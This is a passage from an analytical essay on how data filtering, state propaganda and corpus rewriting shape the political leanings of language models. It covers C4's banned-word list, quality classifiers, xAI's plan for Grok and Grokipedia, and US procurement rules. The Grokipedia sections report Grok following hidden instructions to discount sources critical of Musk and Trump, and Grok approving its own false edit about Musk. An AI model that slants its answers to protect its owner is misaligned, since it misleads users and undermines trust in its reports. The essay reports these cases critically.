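The best argument for removal is that a chatbot hides the source. Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers, told Princeton SPIA that language models "separate the message from the messenger". A newspaper reader can see the newspaper's name, but a chatbot user may mistake a government's line for the general opinion of people who write in Chinese. People who disagree cannot correct that impression, because the same government censors them. In *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*, Hendrix (2026) expects authoritarian governments to keep benefiting from their investment in state media. State outlets can afford to publish for free, while many independent newspapers use paywalls or sue AI companies to keep their articles out of training data.

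However, a lab that removed this text would be judging another country's press. An American company would decide which Chinese articles count as real journalism, and removing the scripts would also make the views of Chinese people who sincerely support the party less common in the training data. They would have much the same complaint as the American conservatives whom Hamilton 68's users took for Russian bots. The language comparison shows that answers in Chinese are more favorable than answers in English, but it doesn't show that the English answers are accurate. The English answers are a reasonable standard for whether China is an autocracy, but a poor one for whether Deng Xiaoping did more good than harm.

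Removing state-scripted news would also leave much of the slant in place. In the Llama experiment, ordinary Chinese web pages made the model more favorable to the government even after the researchers removed everything resembling the official collections. One likely reason is censorship. Waight, Yang and colleagues explain in *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* that a country that bans critical reporting leaves less criticism for a model to learn from. A filter cannot restore that missing criticism. A lab could add more Chinese text from Taiwan or from exiles, but it would then have to decide how much criticism of the party to include. It could not use neutrality of effect to decide, because censors have already set the starting balance.

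A lab can reduce the repetition without making that decision. It could run a pass like the last one in Olmo 3's deduplication over Chinese text, keeping one copy of each long scripted passage and removing the rest. The party's view would stay in the corpus but would no longer appear to be the opinion of thousands of separate websites. The pass would remove the paragraphs the nurse copied and keep whatever she wrote herself. The same rule would apply to an American company's press releases.

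This should reduce memorization, but nobody has tested whether it would make a model's answers less favorable to the government. It would miss short slogans and reworded copies. Still, it addresses the clearly deceptive part of the problem without requiring AI developers in California to rate Chinese news outlets.

### Publicly funded broadcasters

If a lab removed state-scripted articles, it would have to explain why it kept the BBC World Service, which also takes government money. flyingpenguin's *State media control influences LLMs just look at George Washington*, a post on a personal blog, objects that the study's criterion for Chinese state media applies equally to American official narratives. The objection is partly right, since Waight and colleagues write that any large institution can influence models this way, including companies and religious denominations. But their scripted collection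 uses a narrower test than whether an article repeats a national myth. An American textbook, for example, may flatter George Washington even though no government department wrote it.

Funding is a poor test because it groups broadcasters that choose their own stories with newspapers that print what a ministry sends them. Sweden, Norway, Denmark and Finland all have large publicly funded broadcasters and are among the countries with the freest press in the sixth study. In that group, answers in the local language were no more favorable to the country than answers in English. This evidence is indirect, because the study measured each country's media as a whole, but it suggests that public money alone does not produce the slant.

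A lab could instead exclude an article only if a government wrote it or dictated its content, and the publisher hid this from readers. The lab would keep a BBC report because the BBC's own journalists wrote it. It would also keep an article in People's Daily, which may well be dictated, because the newspaper is openly the party's. It would exclude a scripted article in a commercial Chinese newspaper, as well as a police department's press release that a small American newspaper prints under a reporter's name. A lab that applied the rule only to China would be taking a political side.

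A lab that applied the rule everywhere would still find it easier to enforce in some countries than in others. Reporters in a democracy can often obtain the press release and compare it with the article, but China's directives are usually secret, so researchers have to infer them from patterns in the text. If the lab requires documentary proof, it will catch the American newspaper and miss most of the Chinese ones. If it accepts statistical inference for China, it should also accept it at home and publish the error rate for both.

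## Filters for quality and offensive words that also remove political views

Even a lab that never looks for propaganda changes the political content of its corpus when it filters out offensive words and badly written pages. These filters aren't meant to favor any political view, and since 2021 researchers have been measuring whether they do.

### A list of banned words

The best-documented case is C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, which Google researchers built from Common Crawl's April 2019 archive. They dropped every page that contained even one word from a public list of obscene and offensive terms. The list's original purpose was to stop a search engine from suggesting such words as people typed.

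*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version made without the banned-word list. The list reduced the number of pages by 8 percent, from 395 million to 365 million, but reduced the amount of text by 21 percent, since long pages have more chances to contain a banned word.

Much of the lost text was harmless. The researchers sorted a sample of 100,000 removed pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31 percent of the pages, were largely sexual, while others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. Of the identity terms the researchers checked, words for sexual orientation were the most likely to be removed. In the samples they read, 22 percent of the removed pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36 percent of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Some of the lost pages covered legislative debates on same-sex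 marriage.

The list also removed documents in some dialects far more often than others. The researchers used software that estimates a text's dialect from its words, and found that the list had removed 42 percent of documents in African American English and 32 percent in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 percent in white-aligned English. These figures are rough because the software was trained on tweets, which differ from web pages. The gap was still large enough that the researchers advised against using such lists at all.

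The study did not measure political views, and the list's effect on them isn't obvious. A speech for same-sex marriage and a speech against it use many of the same words, so the list may have removed text from both sides without favoring either. But a gay man's account of his own wedding is probably more likely to contain a listed word than a column about "traditional families".

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, applied the same list to web pages from August 2024. Among sentences mentioning people their database could identify, it removed 4.2 percent of those mentioning Western women and 2.3 percent of those mentioning Western men. Part of this gap comes from the list working as intended, since the most commonly removed occupation among the women was pornographic actor.

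### Writing that resembles a chosen example

A quality classifier has no list of forbidden words, so its effects are harder to predict. For GPT-3 (2020), OpenAI trained a classifier to tell ordinary web pages from Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. This second group had its own slant. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, cite a 2016 survey in which 43 percent of Reddit users called themselves liberal and 19 percent conservative. In a public copy of the collection of pages linked from Reddit, the most common sites were the BBC, The Guardian and The Washington Post.

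The researchers rebuilt the classifier and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. School newspapers are a good test because they are the same kind of publication but come from very different places. Articles from richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher, but each effect was small. Articles from an area with 17 percentage points more college graduates scored about one point higher on a scale of 0 to 100, and all the factors together explained only 14 percent of the variation between schools.

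In an appendix, the researchers added the Republican share of the 2016 presidential vote. A share ten points higher was associated with a score about 1.1 points lower, and the effects of rural location and house prices were no longer statistically significant. They left this result out of their main analysis because Republican counties are also more rural, and because they thought wealth and geography were more likely than parents' politics to influence how teenagers write. They are probably right about the cause, but a classifier that marks down rural writing will still remove more text from Republican places, so it isn't neutral in effect. The study can't show that the classifier marks down conservative opinions, since most of the articles were about school life.

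The classifier scored opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the election 35 points higher than pieces about food, so it did not penalise politics as a subject. Accuracy did not raise scores, since articles from reliable and unreliable news sites scored about the same, and one that accused a global elite of wanting to "cull the masses" scored 98. Using "I" or "you" lowered an opinion piece's score by about five points. A resident who writes "I can see the turbines from my kitchen" could therefore score lower than a well-edited conspiracy site.

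In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) tested ten filters on 10.3 million websites whose owners had described themselves on an "about" page. One filter, which the developers of Meta's first Llama model had also used, was a classifier trained to recognise the kind of page that Wikipedia cites. Removing the lowest-scoring tenth of all pages eliminated 21 percent of the pages from blogs, while keeping only the highest-scoring tenth retained 28 percent of the pages from news and media sites.

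But almost every filter favoured individuals' websites over those of organisations, partly because companies' pages tend to be short and repetitive. A set of written rules on length and repetition also favoured blogs over nearly every other kind of site. Whether the wind farm blog stays in the corpus therefore depends heavily on which filter a lab picks. The Wikipedia-based classifier is more likely to keep the regional newspaper's report on the dispute than the residents' own posts, and the residents' views would then appear only as the reporter chose to quote them.

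Developers still use quality classifiers, but train them on different examples of good text. *SmolLM2* (2025), a report on a small open model, compares two popular corpora. FineWeb-Edu contains pages rated as educational by a classifier trained on a Llama model's ratings, while DCLM has more varied and conversational text. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) describes versions of both corpora's classifiers for other languages, and finds that the choice between them only modestly affects the resulting models' performance. Neither paper measures political content. But if two classifiers that keep different text produce about equally capable models, a lab choosing between them can also consider which one removes fewer people's views.

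### The political leaning of current corpora

Two recent studies measured the political leanings of finished corpora. In *From Data to Model in Bias*, Jaebeom You, Jaewon Lee and colleagues (2026) had language models play people with different outlooks and rate C4's text on 15 contested topics. The text leaned clearly left on social questions such as abortion and LGBTQ rights and was fairly balanced on economic ones. C4's list of banned words had removed a lot of text about gay people, so a filter can evidently remove much text about a group and still leave text that mostly supports that group. C4 also exists in a version made without the list, so researchers could rate both versions to measure how far the list shifted the balance.

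*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) is the broader study. It covers three model families, Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, whose training data is public and barely overlaps. The researchers analysed a random sample of 175,000 to 474,000 English documents from each pretraining corpus, excluding collections of code and mathematics. Two language models labeled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. The researchers told the models to consider the document's vocabulary ("estate tax" or "death tax", for example), the positions it took and what it left out. "Neutral" covered both centrist and apolitical documents.

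| Corpus | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, main pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, late pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example answers | Olmo 3, post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
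| Preferred and rejected answers | Olmo 3, post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every corpus. The post-training data had fewer political documents, but they were far more one-sided. Web filters probably don't explain that imbalance, because developers write, generate or pick examples specifically for post-training. Common subjects included stereotypes, discrimination and harmful requests, so part of the skew may come from examples that teach a model to avoid giving offense.

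The researchers then compared the data with the models' own answers on eight policy issues, among them migration, welfare, the environment, and law and order. For each issue, they took the number of documents in favor of a policy, subtracted the number against, and divided by the total of the two. The Pile sample had 1,061 documents in favor of more environmental protection and 313 against:

(1,061 − 313) / (1,061 + 313) ≈ 0.54

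They scored the models on the same scale, from −1 to 1, using 239 statements from European websites that help voters choose a party. One statement was about free childcare for at least three days a week. They put each statement to a model in 72 versions and collected 30 answers to each version, because models often change their answer when the wording changes.

Across seven model-corpus pairs, the average correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match. For Olmo 3, the correlation was already above 0.9 before post-training. For Pythia and the Pile, it was 0.66 and not statistically significant, because Pythia gave many unusable answers.

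The average correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Each correlation rests on eight points, one for each issue, and five of the seven pairings involve versions of Olmo 3. A bigger problem is that the corpora are so alike. The scores of RefinedWeb and the Pile have a correlation of 0.997, so Falcon 2's answers must match the Pile, which it wasn't trained on, almost as well as they match RefinedWeb, which it was. The result therefore shows that models take roughly the positions common in the text that labs collect, but not that changing one corpus would change the model trained on it. Ceron and colleagues say that they found a correlation, not a cause. Waight and colleagues provide better evidence of a cause with an experiment in which they trained Llama on Chinese state-scripted news. *From Data to Model in Bias* also reports that further training on slanted text affected a model's answers.

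Curation seems to have had little effect on which way the corpora leaned, since they all leaned the same way on each of the eight issues. The more curated Olmo 3 corpora differed from the other two mainly in how strongly they leaned, especially on foreign policy and free markets. They also had a smaller surplus of left-leaning documents, the opposite of what would be expected if quality filters removed conservative views. But this is weak evidence that they don't, because the corpora began with different raw material. In the previous generation, Olmo 2, the more curated corpus had a larger surplus in the study, with about 3.1 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one, compared with about 2.8 in the main corpus.

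The labels have errors too. On news articles that people had already labeled, the two language models identified 75 percent of the right-leaning articles but only 59 percent of the left-leaning ones, so the real imbalance may be larger. But about 95 percent of the pretraining documents were labeled neutral, so if even a small share of neutral documents were mislabeled as political, they could make up a good part of the documents labeled political.

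As a check, the researchers looked at which news outlets the political documents came from. Among documents from outlets whose leaning they knew, 80 to 86 percent came from left-leaning outlets. However, 74 of the 94 outlets on their list (79 percent) counted as left-leaning, so the check is weaker evidence than it seems.

### When a known effect becomes a choice

An imbalance in a corpus is not evidence that anyone suppressed the smaller side. To show suppression, researchers would have to compare the text before and after filtering, but Ceron and colleagues compared finished corpora. The web may lean left before any lab filters it. For example, if conservatives make more of their arguments on talk radio and progressives more of theirs in free online magazines, a crawler that collects only text will find more progressive arguments.

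Ceron and colleagues want labs to document what is in their data, so that outsiders can trace a model's behavior back to it, rather than aim for an equal balance of views. They argue that real neutrality is impossible, since giving every opinion the same room would mean making room for defenses of Nazism. Balance is also hard to define because the political middle differs between countries. The study's labels follow American party lines, and an article supporting public health insurance that looks left-leaning in the United States would be unremarkable in Britain.

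The opposite argument is that a lab can no longer call its filter's effects unintended once it knows about them. Suppose a town council holds all its hearings on Saturdays because it overlooked its observant Jewish residents. If they complain and the council keeps the schedule, it has decided that their attendance matters less than its convenience. Similarly, a lab that used C4's list of banned words in 2019 may not have known what the list removed, but a lab that uses it now can look up the figures. Gururangan and colleagues go further and say that any quality filter "necessarily implies a value judgment", whether or not its makers notice.

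Every filter changes the corpus in some way, which is a problem for this argument. A lab that adjusts its corpus until the shares of left-wing and right-wing views look correct makes a more political choice than a lab that leaves those shares alone.

Labs can fix some filtering errors, though, without deciding how much text on a political topic their corpus should contain. Engineers used the list of banned words to remove obscene and hateful pages. By that standard, removing a page about a marriage bill is a mistake, whatever one thinks of the bill.

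Quality classifiers are harder to judge this way, because a preference for edited prose over blog posts is roughly what the engineers asked for. The lab has to decide whether it wants that preference and what it loses as a result. It could take equal numbers of authentic posts from both sides of several disputes, run the classifier on them, and compare how many it rejects from each side. A gap would not prove the filter unfair, since one side may post more spam. But the lab would then know about the gap and have to give a reason for keeping the filter.

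Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and found few attempts to reduce the harm that filters do to minorities, although researchers have documented this harm since 2021. Developers have also become vaguer about their filters. In its report on Gemma, for instance, Google says little more than that it used rules and classifiers to remove harmful or low-quality content.

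### Alternatives to deletion

A lab that doubts its filter can include low-scoring pages in training less often instead of deleting them. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 posts against wind farms and 1,000 in favor, and a quality classifier gives low scores to 400 of the first group and 200 of the second. If the lab deletes the low scorers, 600 posts against and 800 in favor remain, and the opponents' share falls from 50 percent to 43. If it includes each low scorer with a probability of one half, about 800 against and 900 in favor remain, and the share falls only to 47 percent. An argument that appears only in low-scoring posts may also stay in the training data.

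This technique is established. Lucy and colleagues list GPT-3 and the Pile among the projects whose engineers sampled pages according to their scores instead of using a fixed cut-off. There is also some evidence that heavy deletion itself harms models. Gururangan and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which aggressive filtering with a GPT-3-style classifier made models worse at later tasks. None of this work tested whether lower weights preserve political views, but they would probably help, because some of the low-scoring pages would stay in the data. Lower weights are a poor remedy for a proven influence operation, because even halving the text from a large campaign would leave a lot of it in the data.

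A lab can also combine text chosen by different classifiers. *SmolLM2* mixed 60 percent FineWeb-Edu with 40 percent DCLM and found that the mixture nearly matched FineWeb-Edu on tests of knowledge and DCLM on tests of common sense. The goal was better performance, but mixing should also reduce the effect of each classifier's quirks, since one may accept a chatty post that the other rejects.

The lab could also label each page's source by putting its web address at the top of the text, so that the model learns to associate the words with where they came from. With enough examples, it might learn that a certain claim is typical of RT or of a particular party's website, rather than only that people often make it. This would suit openly partisan text, which a lab has little reason to delete.

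None of the studies above tested labels, so the case for them rests mostly on reasoning. The public versions of the Pile and of Olmo 3's post-training data do not include web addresses, so a lab that reuses this data would have nothing to put on the label. A label should state a fact that others can check, such as the address or the owner. Labeling pages "pro-Russian" because of their content would repeat Hamilton 68's mistake in the training data.

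A lab may also have reason to keep text it is sure is bad, because a model may need examples of such text to recognise it. Stranisci and Hardmeier cite a 2024 study by Longpre and colleagues in which removing toxic text from the pretraining data made models worse at identifying it. They also report that the developers of Llama 3 detected toxic content without removing it, and used that information at a later stage. Keeping propaganda in the data may likewise help models recognise it, but that is a guess. Insults are usually recognisable from their words, but a planted article may read just like a sincere one, so more examples may not help a model tell them apart.

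A model could probably learn what the Pravda network's articles look like from a few thousand labeled examples, while leaving in millions of unlabeled ones would mostly teach it their claims. If a lab stores the rejected pages outside the training corpus, they can't influence the model, but engineers can still search them for authentic pages rejected by mistake and restore those before training the next model.

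## xAI's plan to rewrite the record, and Grokipedia

In June 2025 Elon Musk announced that his AI company, xAI, planned to have its chatbot, Grok, correct the text that later versions of Grok would learn from. This would change the claims in the text, whereas a filter only keeps or removes pages.

### The announcement

Musk wrote on X on June 20 that the next version of Grok would "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors" (Ngo, *Elon Musk says he is using his AI tool Grok to rewrite human knowledge*, 2025). xAI would then retrain Grok on the result because, he said, models trained on "uncorrected data" contained "far too much garbage". Musk had spent the previous week complaining about Grok's answers, and had accused it of "parroting legacy media" (Axios, *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale*, 2025).

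He also asked X users to send "divisive facts" for training Grok, meaning things that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true". Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, found false claims among the replies, including that second-hand smoke isn't real and that Michelle Obama is a man. xAI has not said whether it used any of the replies for training.

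Musk later described the method on the All-In podcast, as reported in Telecomlive's *Grok can rewrite Wikipedia to remove falsehoods and add missing context*. Grok would read a page, determine what was "true, partially true, false, or missing", and then rewrite it to remove the falsehoods, correct the half-truths and add context. He used Wikipedia as his example but said the method also applied to books, PDFs and websites.

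### What xAI is known to have done

Nobody outside xAI knows whether it ever trained a model on a rewritten corpus. The company released Grok 4 on July 9, less than three weeks after the announcement. That is probably too little time to rewrite much of the web and pretrain a large model on the result, though xAI could have used a smaller set of rewritten text in post-training. According to *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, xAI did not disclose the model's training methods or datasets.

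Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, which scores the company on how much it discloses, gave it zero on all 20 indicators about training data. One indicator covered any processing that "substantively changes the content of the data", which would include the rewriting Musk had proposed.

The company, now called SpaceXAI, has since disclosed a little more. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), written for the European Union and updated in August, lists the public internet as the main source. SpaceXAI also reports using its own models to write text for "targeted training objectives", such as subjects and languages where training text is scarce. The summary mentions filters and deduplication, but it doesn't mention Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that Grok writes, or any correction of existing pages. The *Grok 4.5 Model Card* adds that pretraining used some "data generated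 internally", which could include rewritten web pages but could equally mean programming exercises.

### Rephrasing a page and changing its claims

AI developers also have models rewrite web text for reasons unrelated to politics. When a page has useful information in broken sentences, a developer may ask a model to restate it in clear prose, or as questions and answers, and then train on the new version. The rewriting is supposed to leave the claims unchanged, and in Graf and colleagues' test, most of the planted claims were unchanged.

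Suppose the small-town blogger writes, "them turbines are SO loud we cant sleep w the windows open and the council wont even measure it". A model asked to rephrase this might write, "The turbines are so loud that we cannot sleep with the windows open, and the council refuses to measure the noise." Some of her anger is gone, but she would recognise both claims as hers.

A model asked to correct the sentence might write, "Some residents complain about the turbines, although modern turbines are no louder than a refrigerator at that distance." This version turns her lost sleep into a complaint, drops the council's refusal and adds a comparison she would dispute. It could be accurate and still misrepresent her.

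Anyone can check the rephrased sentence against her post, but checking the corrected one would require noise measurements from her street, which she says the council won't take. The model is no longer rephrasing when it relies on something outside the page to decide what the page should claim.

Some corrections beyond that point are harmless. If the blogger gave the wrong date for a council meeting, hardly anyone would mind a model fixing it. But Musk also wanted Grok to add missing context, and people on opposite sides of a political argument often disagree about what is missing. The blogger thinks the missing context is the council's refusal, while the wind company thinks it is the refrigerator.

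Rewriting on a large scale would also make documents less independent. If Grok added the refrigerator comparison to a thousand posts about turbines, a model trained on them would learn from a thousand documents that agreed, although the judgment came only from Grok. Influence operations create the same false impression of agreement.

### How Grok writes and corrects Grokipedia

Grokipedia is the part of this project that the public can read. xAI launched it on October 27, 2025, with about 885,000 articles, and by August 2026 its home page listed more than 6 million. Musk said it began when his team told Grok to go through the top million Wikipedia articles and "add, modify and delete" (Tuquero, 2025).

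*What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) compared nearly all of Grokipedia's launch articles with Wikipedia's. It found that 56 percent carried a notice that the text was adapted from Wikipedia. These articles stayed close to the originals and had a public log of Grok's changes. The other articles differed more and had no log, so readers could not see what Grok had changed in the articles it had probably changed most. Even some of these were copies, such as an article on an Indian power station that kept Wikipedia's ungrammatical phrase "Commissioned on 1996". Indicator's *Grokipedia cites a Nazi forum and fringe conspiracy websites* adds that the heavily rewritten entries were often about more sensitive topics.

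Readers can suggest a change through a form, but only Grok can approve it. A volunteer who had submitted more than 100 suggestions told the journalist Charlie Savage that users cite sources and try to persuade Grok to accept the change (*Fixing Grokipedia's Fake News*, 2026).

By early 2026, Grok itself was making more than three-quarters of the suggested edits to Grokipedia, according to the Tow Center, a journalism research group at Columbia University. The center published its analysis in CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* in February 2026. Grok accepted two-thirds of its own suggestions and 70 percent of those from people. For example, it rejected its own proposal to add a congresswoman's quarrel with a television host to her entry because the quarrel was too minor.

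The process can still go wrong when the proposer and judge share blind spots. On January 31, Grok suggested adding to Musk's entry that he had never been mentioned in the files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The day before, the US government had released a batch of the files that mentioned him several times.

Grokipedia then stopped reviewing suggested edits without announcing it. *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026) examined 34,519 pages and found no decision on any suggestion after late April. By August, 13,002 suggestions were waiting. The public record of earlier decisions had also become unreliable. After an apparent mass rewrite in March, the site relabelled many accepted suggestions as rejected because it could no longer find the passages they referred to. In the article on the actress Prunella Scales, nine of ten approved edits were now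 marked as rejected, although the text seemed to include them.

Grok began processing suggestions again in late September, according to CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026). For the previous five months, a person with a false biography on Grokipedia had no human or machine to appeal to.

### Grokipedia's sources and political leaning

Triedman and Mantzarlis also compared the sources the two encyclopedias cite. They used a list of source ratings kept by Wikipedia's editors and, separately, reliability scores that other researchers compiled from expert ratings of news sites.

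| Measure, October 2025 | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to sources that Wikipedia's editors rate generally reliable | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to sources that they rate generally unreliable | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Articles citing at least one source that they have blacklisted | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| Citations to sites scoring 0.6 or more out of 1 in the separate ratings | 27.4% | 21.3% |

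Wikipedia will naturally do well on a list made by its own editors, and Musk's complaint is partly about those editors' judgment. Triedman also works part-time as a contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise, which is connected to Wikipedia, though he did this study independently. But Wikipedia also does better on the separate scores, and some of Grokipedia's sources are hard to defend by any standard. Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times, while Wikipedia never cited it.

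A later study looked for political slant in the articles themselves. Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, had four language models rate 1,394 pairs of articles about government ministers and other senior politicians. On average, the models judged 39 percent of Grokipedia's articles biased, compared with 30 percent of Wikipedia's, and even Grok rated Grokipedia slightly more biased.

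Grokipedia described politicians from economically right-wing parties more favorably and those whose parties supported gay rights less favorably. Wikipedia favored the supporters of gay rights, but only about a third as strongly as Grokipedia favored the economic right. The researchers based their definition of neutrality on Wikipedia's policy, which might have helped Wikipedia. When they removed the definition and repeated the test on 100 pairs, 86 percent of the ratings stayed exactly the same. They did not check whether people would agree with the models' ratings.

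Factual errors are common too. In *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, the journalism professor Bill Adair (2026) reports that Grokipedia has two articles about him. One merges him with a dead baseball player of the same name, and he counted 32 errors in the other. Wikipedia's article about him had none. He still thinks Grokipedia finds details Wikipedia lacks and can add balance to articles that need it.

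### The case for correcting a corpus

Musk is right that an uncorrected corpus isn't neutral. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every corpus that Ceron and colleagues measured. Wikipedia, which many labs treat as a model of good text, relies heavily on established media. Mainstream news outlets make up 40 of its 100 most-cited sites, compared with 29 of Grokipedia's. Respected authorities can also be wrong or too certain, as Facebook found after it banned claims that the coronavirus was man-made. A lab that trains on such text unchanged passes the errors on to its model.

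Correcting a page also has an advantage over filtering it out for one false sentence, because a careful rewrite could fix that sentence and keep the rest.

Musk's plan was also unusually public. Few chatbot users know what their chatbot's quality classifier removed, but anyone who disliked Musk's idea could criticise it or choose another chatbot. However, he announced only the aim. The public would also need to see which claims Grok changed, and xAI has resisted even much smaller disclosures. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports that xAI sued over a state disclosure law, arguing that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public".

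### One owner's idea of an error

The main objection is that one man would control what counted as an error. The internet researcher Ryan McGrady told the Tow Center that Grokipedia is "unambiguously one person's encyclopedia project". The owner of a rewritten corpus would have the same control, and nobody else could read the text. Musk is also a party to many of the disputes it covers, including some about himself.

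In February 2025, users who asked Grok to show its reasoning discovered that it had instructions to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Czopek reports that an xAI engineer blamed an employee, said Musk was not involved, and reversed the change. If xAI had instead rewritten the critical articles before training, there would have been no instructions to find, and the company could not have undone the change the same day.

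Grok's judgment is also a problem, because Grok learned from the text it would be correcting. In *Grokipedia*, Wikipedia co-founder Larry Sanger traced several errors in an early article to bad sources that Grok had relied on uncritically. Newer models may well catch more of these errors. But a more accurate model would not make the process legitimate, because people who disagreed with a correction would still have no way to see or challenge it.

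Grokipedia's readers can at least see an article and complain about it. The blogger would not know that a private copy of her post now compared turbines to refrigerators. If Grok deleted her claim about the council, she would not know to ask anyone to restore it.

### Why authenticity plays no part

Under Musk's method, Grok would judge whether a statement is true, regardless of who made it. It would change the blogger's sincere, signed post if it judged her wrong, and leave a fake resident's post alone if it judged the claim correct. Evidence about accounts, servers or hidden owners, which can justify removing the Pravda network, would not affect either decision. On political subjects, xAI would be deciding the political question directly.

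The same distinction applies to other labs that find Grokipedia in their crawls. DiResta and Robertson quote an estimate that AI systems have cited it about 356,000 times, compared with roughly 25 million times for Wikipedia. Grokipedia is openly the work of Musk's company and its chatbot, so it is not inauthentic speech. A lab could reasonably exclude it for containing too many errors, but the lab should state that reason and apply the same standard to other error-prone sites, whatever their politics.

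## Government rules on what models may say and what labs must disclose

If Musk did rewrite Grok's training text, the people who use Grok could only take his word for the result or switch to another chatbot. A government could help them with a content rule or a disclosure rule. A content rule tells a lab what its model may say, so an official who enforces it has to judge the model's answers about the wind farm. Under a disclosure rule, the lab must reveal what it did, and the official only has to check that the account is true. China openly imposes content rules, requiring Chinese companies to keep their models to the Communist Party's official narratives. American federal policy since 2025 has mixed the two.

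### Conditions on the models the US government buys

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on July 23, 2025. It allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and to admit uncertainty where reliable information is missing or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires it to be a nonpartisan tool that doesn't slant its answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in the answers unless a user asks for those judgments or can easily find out about them.

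If a lab had copied Facebook's 2021 ban on claims that the coronavirus was man-made, it might have broken the first principle, because its model would probably have presented an open question as settled.

Because the second principle includes the word "intentionally", it mostly requires labs to be neutral in their aims. A lab that deliberately removed the posts of wind farm opponents would probably break it if the removal showed in the model's answers, but a lab whose quality classifier happened to mark down rural writing would not. It is less clear whether a lab would break it by keeping the classifier after learning of this effect.

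The order's definition of DEI is not neutral, though, and the order gives no example of right-wing dogma. The definition covers the distortion of facts about race or sex, which people of any party could object to, but also the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. One of the order's examples is a model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in pictures, which was a factual error. But whether systemic racism explains a gap in house prices is a political argument, and a model that always took the administration's side would not be neutral either.

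In December 2025, Russell Vought, the director of the White House budget office, sent agencies a memo on how to apply the order. The memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), restates the second principle without the words "such as DEI". Its wording is therefore more even-handed, but the memo implements the order and doesn't replace it.

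Every vendor has to hand over at least four things:

- the developer's policy on acceptable uses of the model
- a model, system or data card, which is a document that typically summarises the training process, known risks and test scores
- guides for the people who will use the model
- a way for those people to tell the vendor about answers that violate the two principles

A data card might describe the lab's filters, but nothing on this list requires it to. An agency that wants more assurance can ask what the developer did in pretraining and post-training that would affect the factual accuracy of its model's answers. It can also ask for the system prompt (the standing instructions a chatbot receives before the user types anything), the kinds of output the developer blocks, and the results of bias tests. Finally, it can ask about any change the developer made to comply with the rules of a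 government other than the US federal government. A lab that had removed RT because of European sanctions would have to tell an agency that asked.

The question about pretraining comes closest to exposing a political filter. A lab could answer it with its list of blocked sites and the examples used to train its quality classifier, or it could say only that it had removed low-quality text, which is about as much as Google disclosed for Gemma. Vought also told agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data where they can, and noted that many of them buy through resellers, who may depend on the developer for information. The lab's answers go to the agency buying the model, and the memo does not require anyone to publish them.

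Bias tests have a different weakness. One kind that Vought mentions uses paired prompts, such as requests for a speech in favor of a wind farm and a speech against it. If one speech is much better, the model has a slant, but the test doesn't show where the slant came from. A lab could also remove every post by the residents who oppose the wind farm and still pass, because its model would write a fluent speech against wind farms in general. That speech would leave out what the residents knew, such as the council's refusal to measure the noise.

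Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to give their staff a way to report answers that violate the principles. A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose the contract, and under the order it must then pay the cost of removing the model. Only users of the model can start this complaints process. That excludes a blogger whose post a filter removed from the training data, and officials who use the model can hardly report that an argument is missing if they have never seen it. The memo also exempts national security systems and expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

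A government has more freedom to choose what it buys than to regulate what other people buy. Even Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), three advocacy groups that oppose the administration's wider plans, concede in *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026) that the order "may well be permissible" for federal purchases. The order describes the government as hesitant to regulate models in the private market. But a lab is unlikely to train one model for the government and another for everyone else, and Trump wanted the order's effect to spread beyond federal purchases. When he signed it, he encouraged all American companies to join in "rejecting poisonous Marxism in our technology", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

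### The FTC's theory of deception

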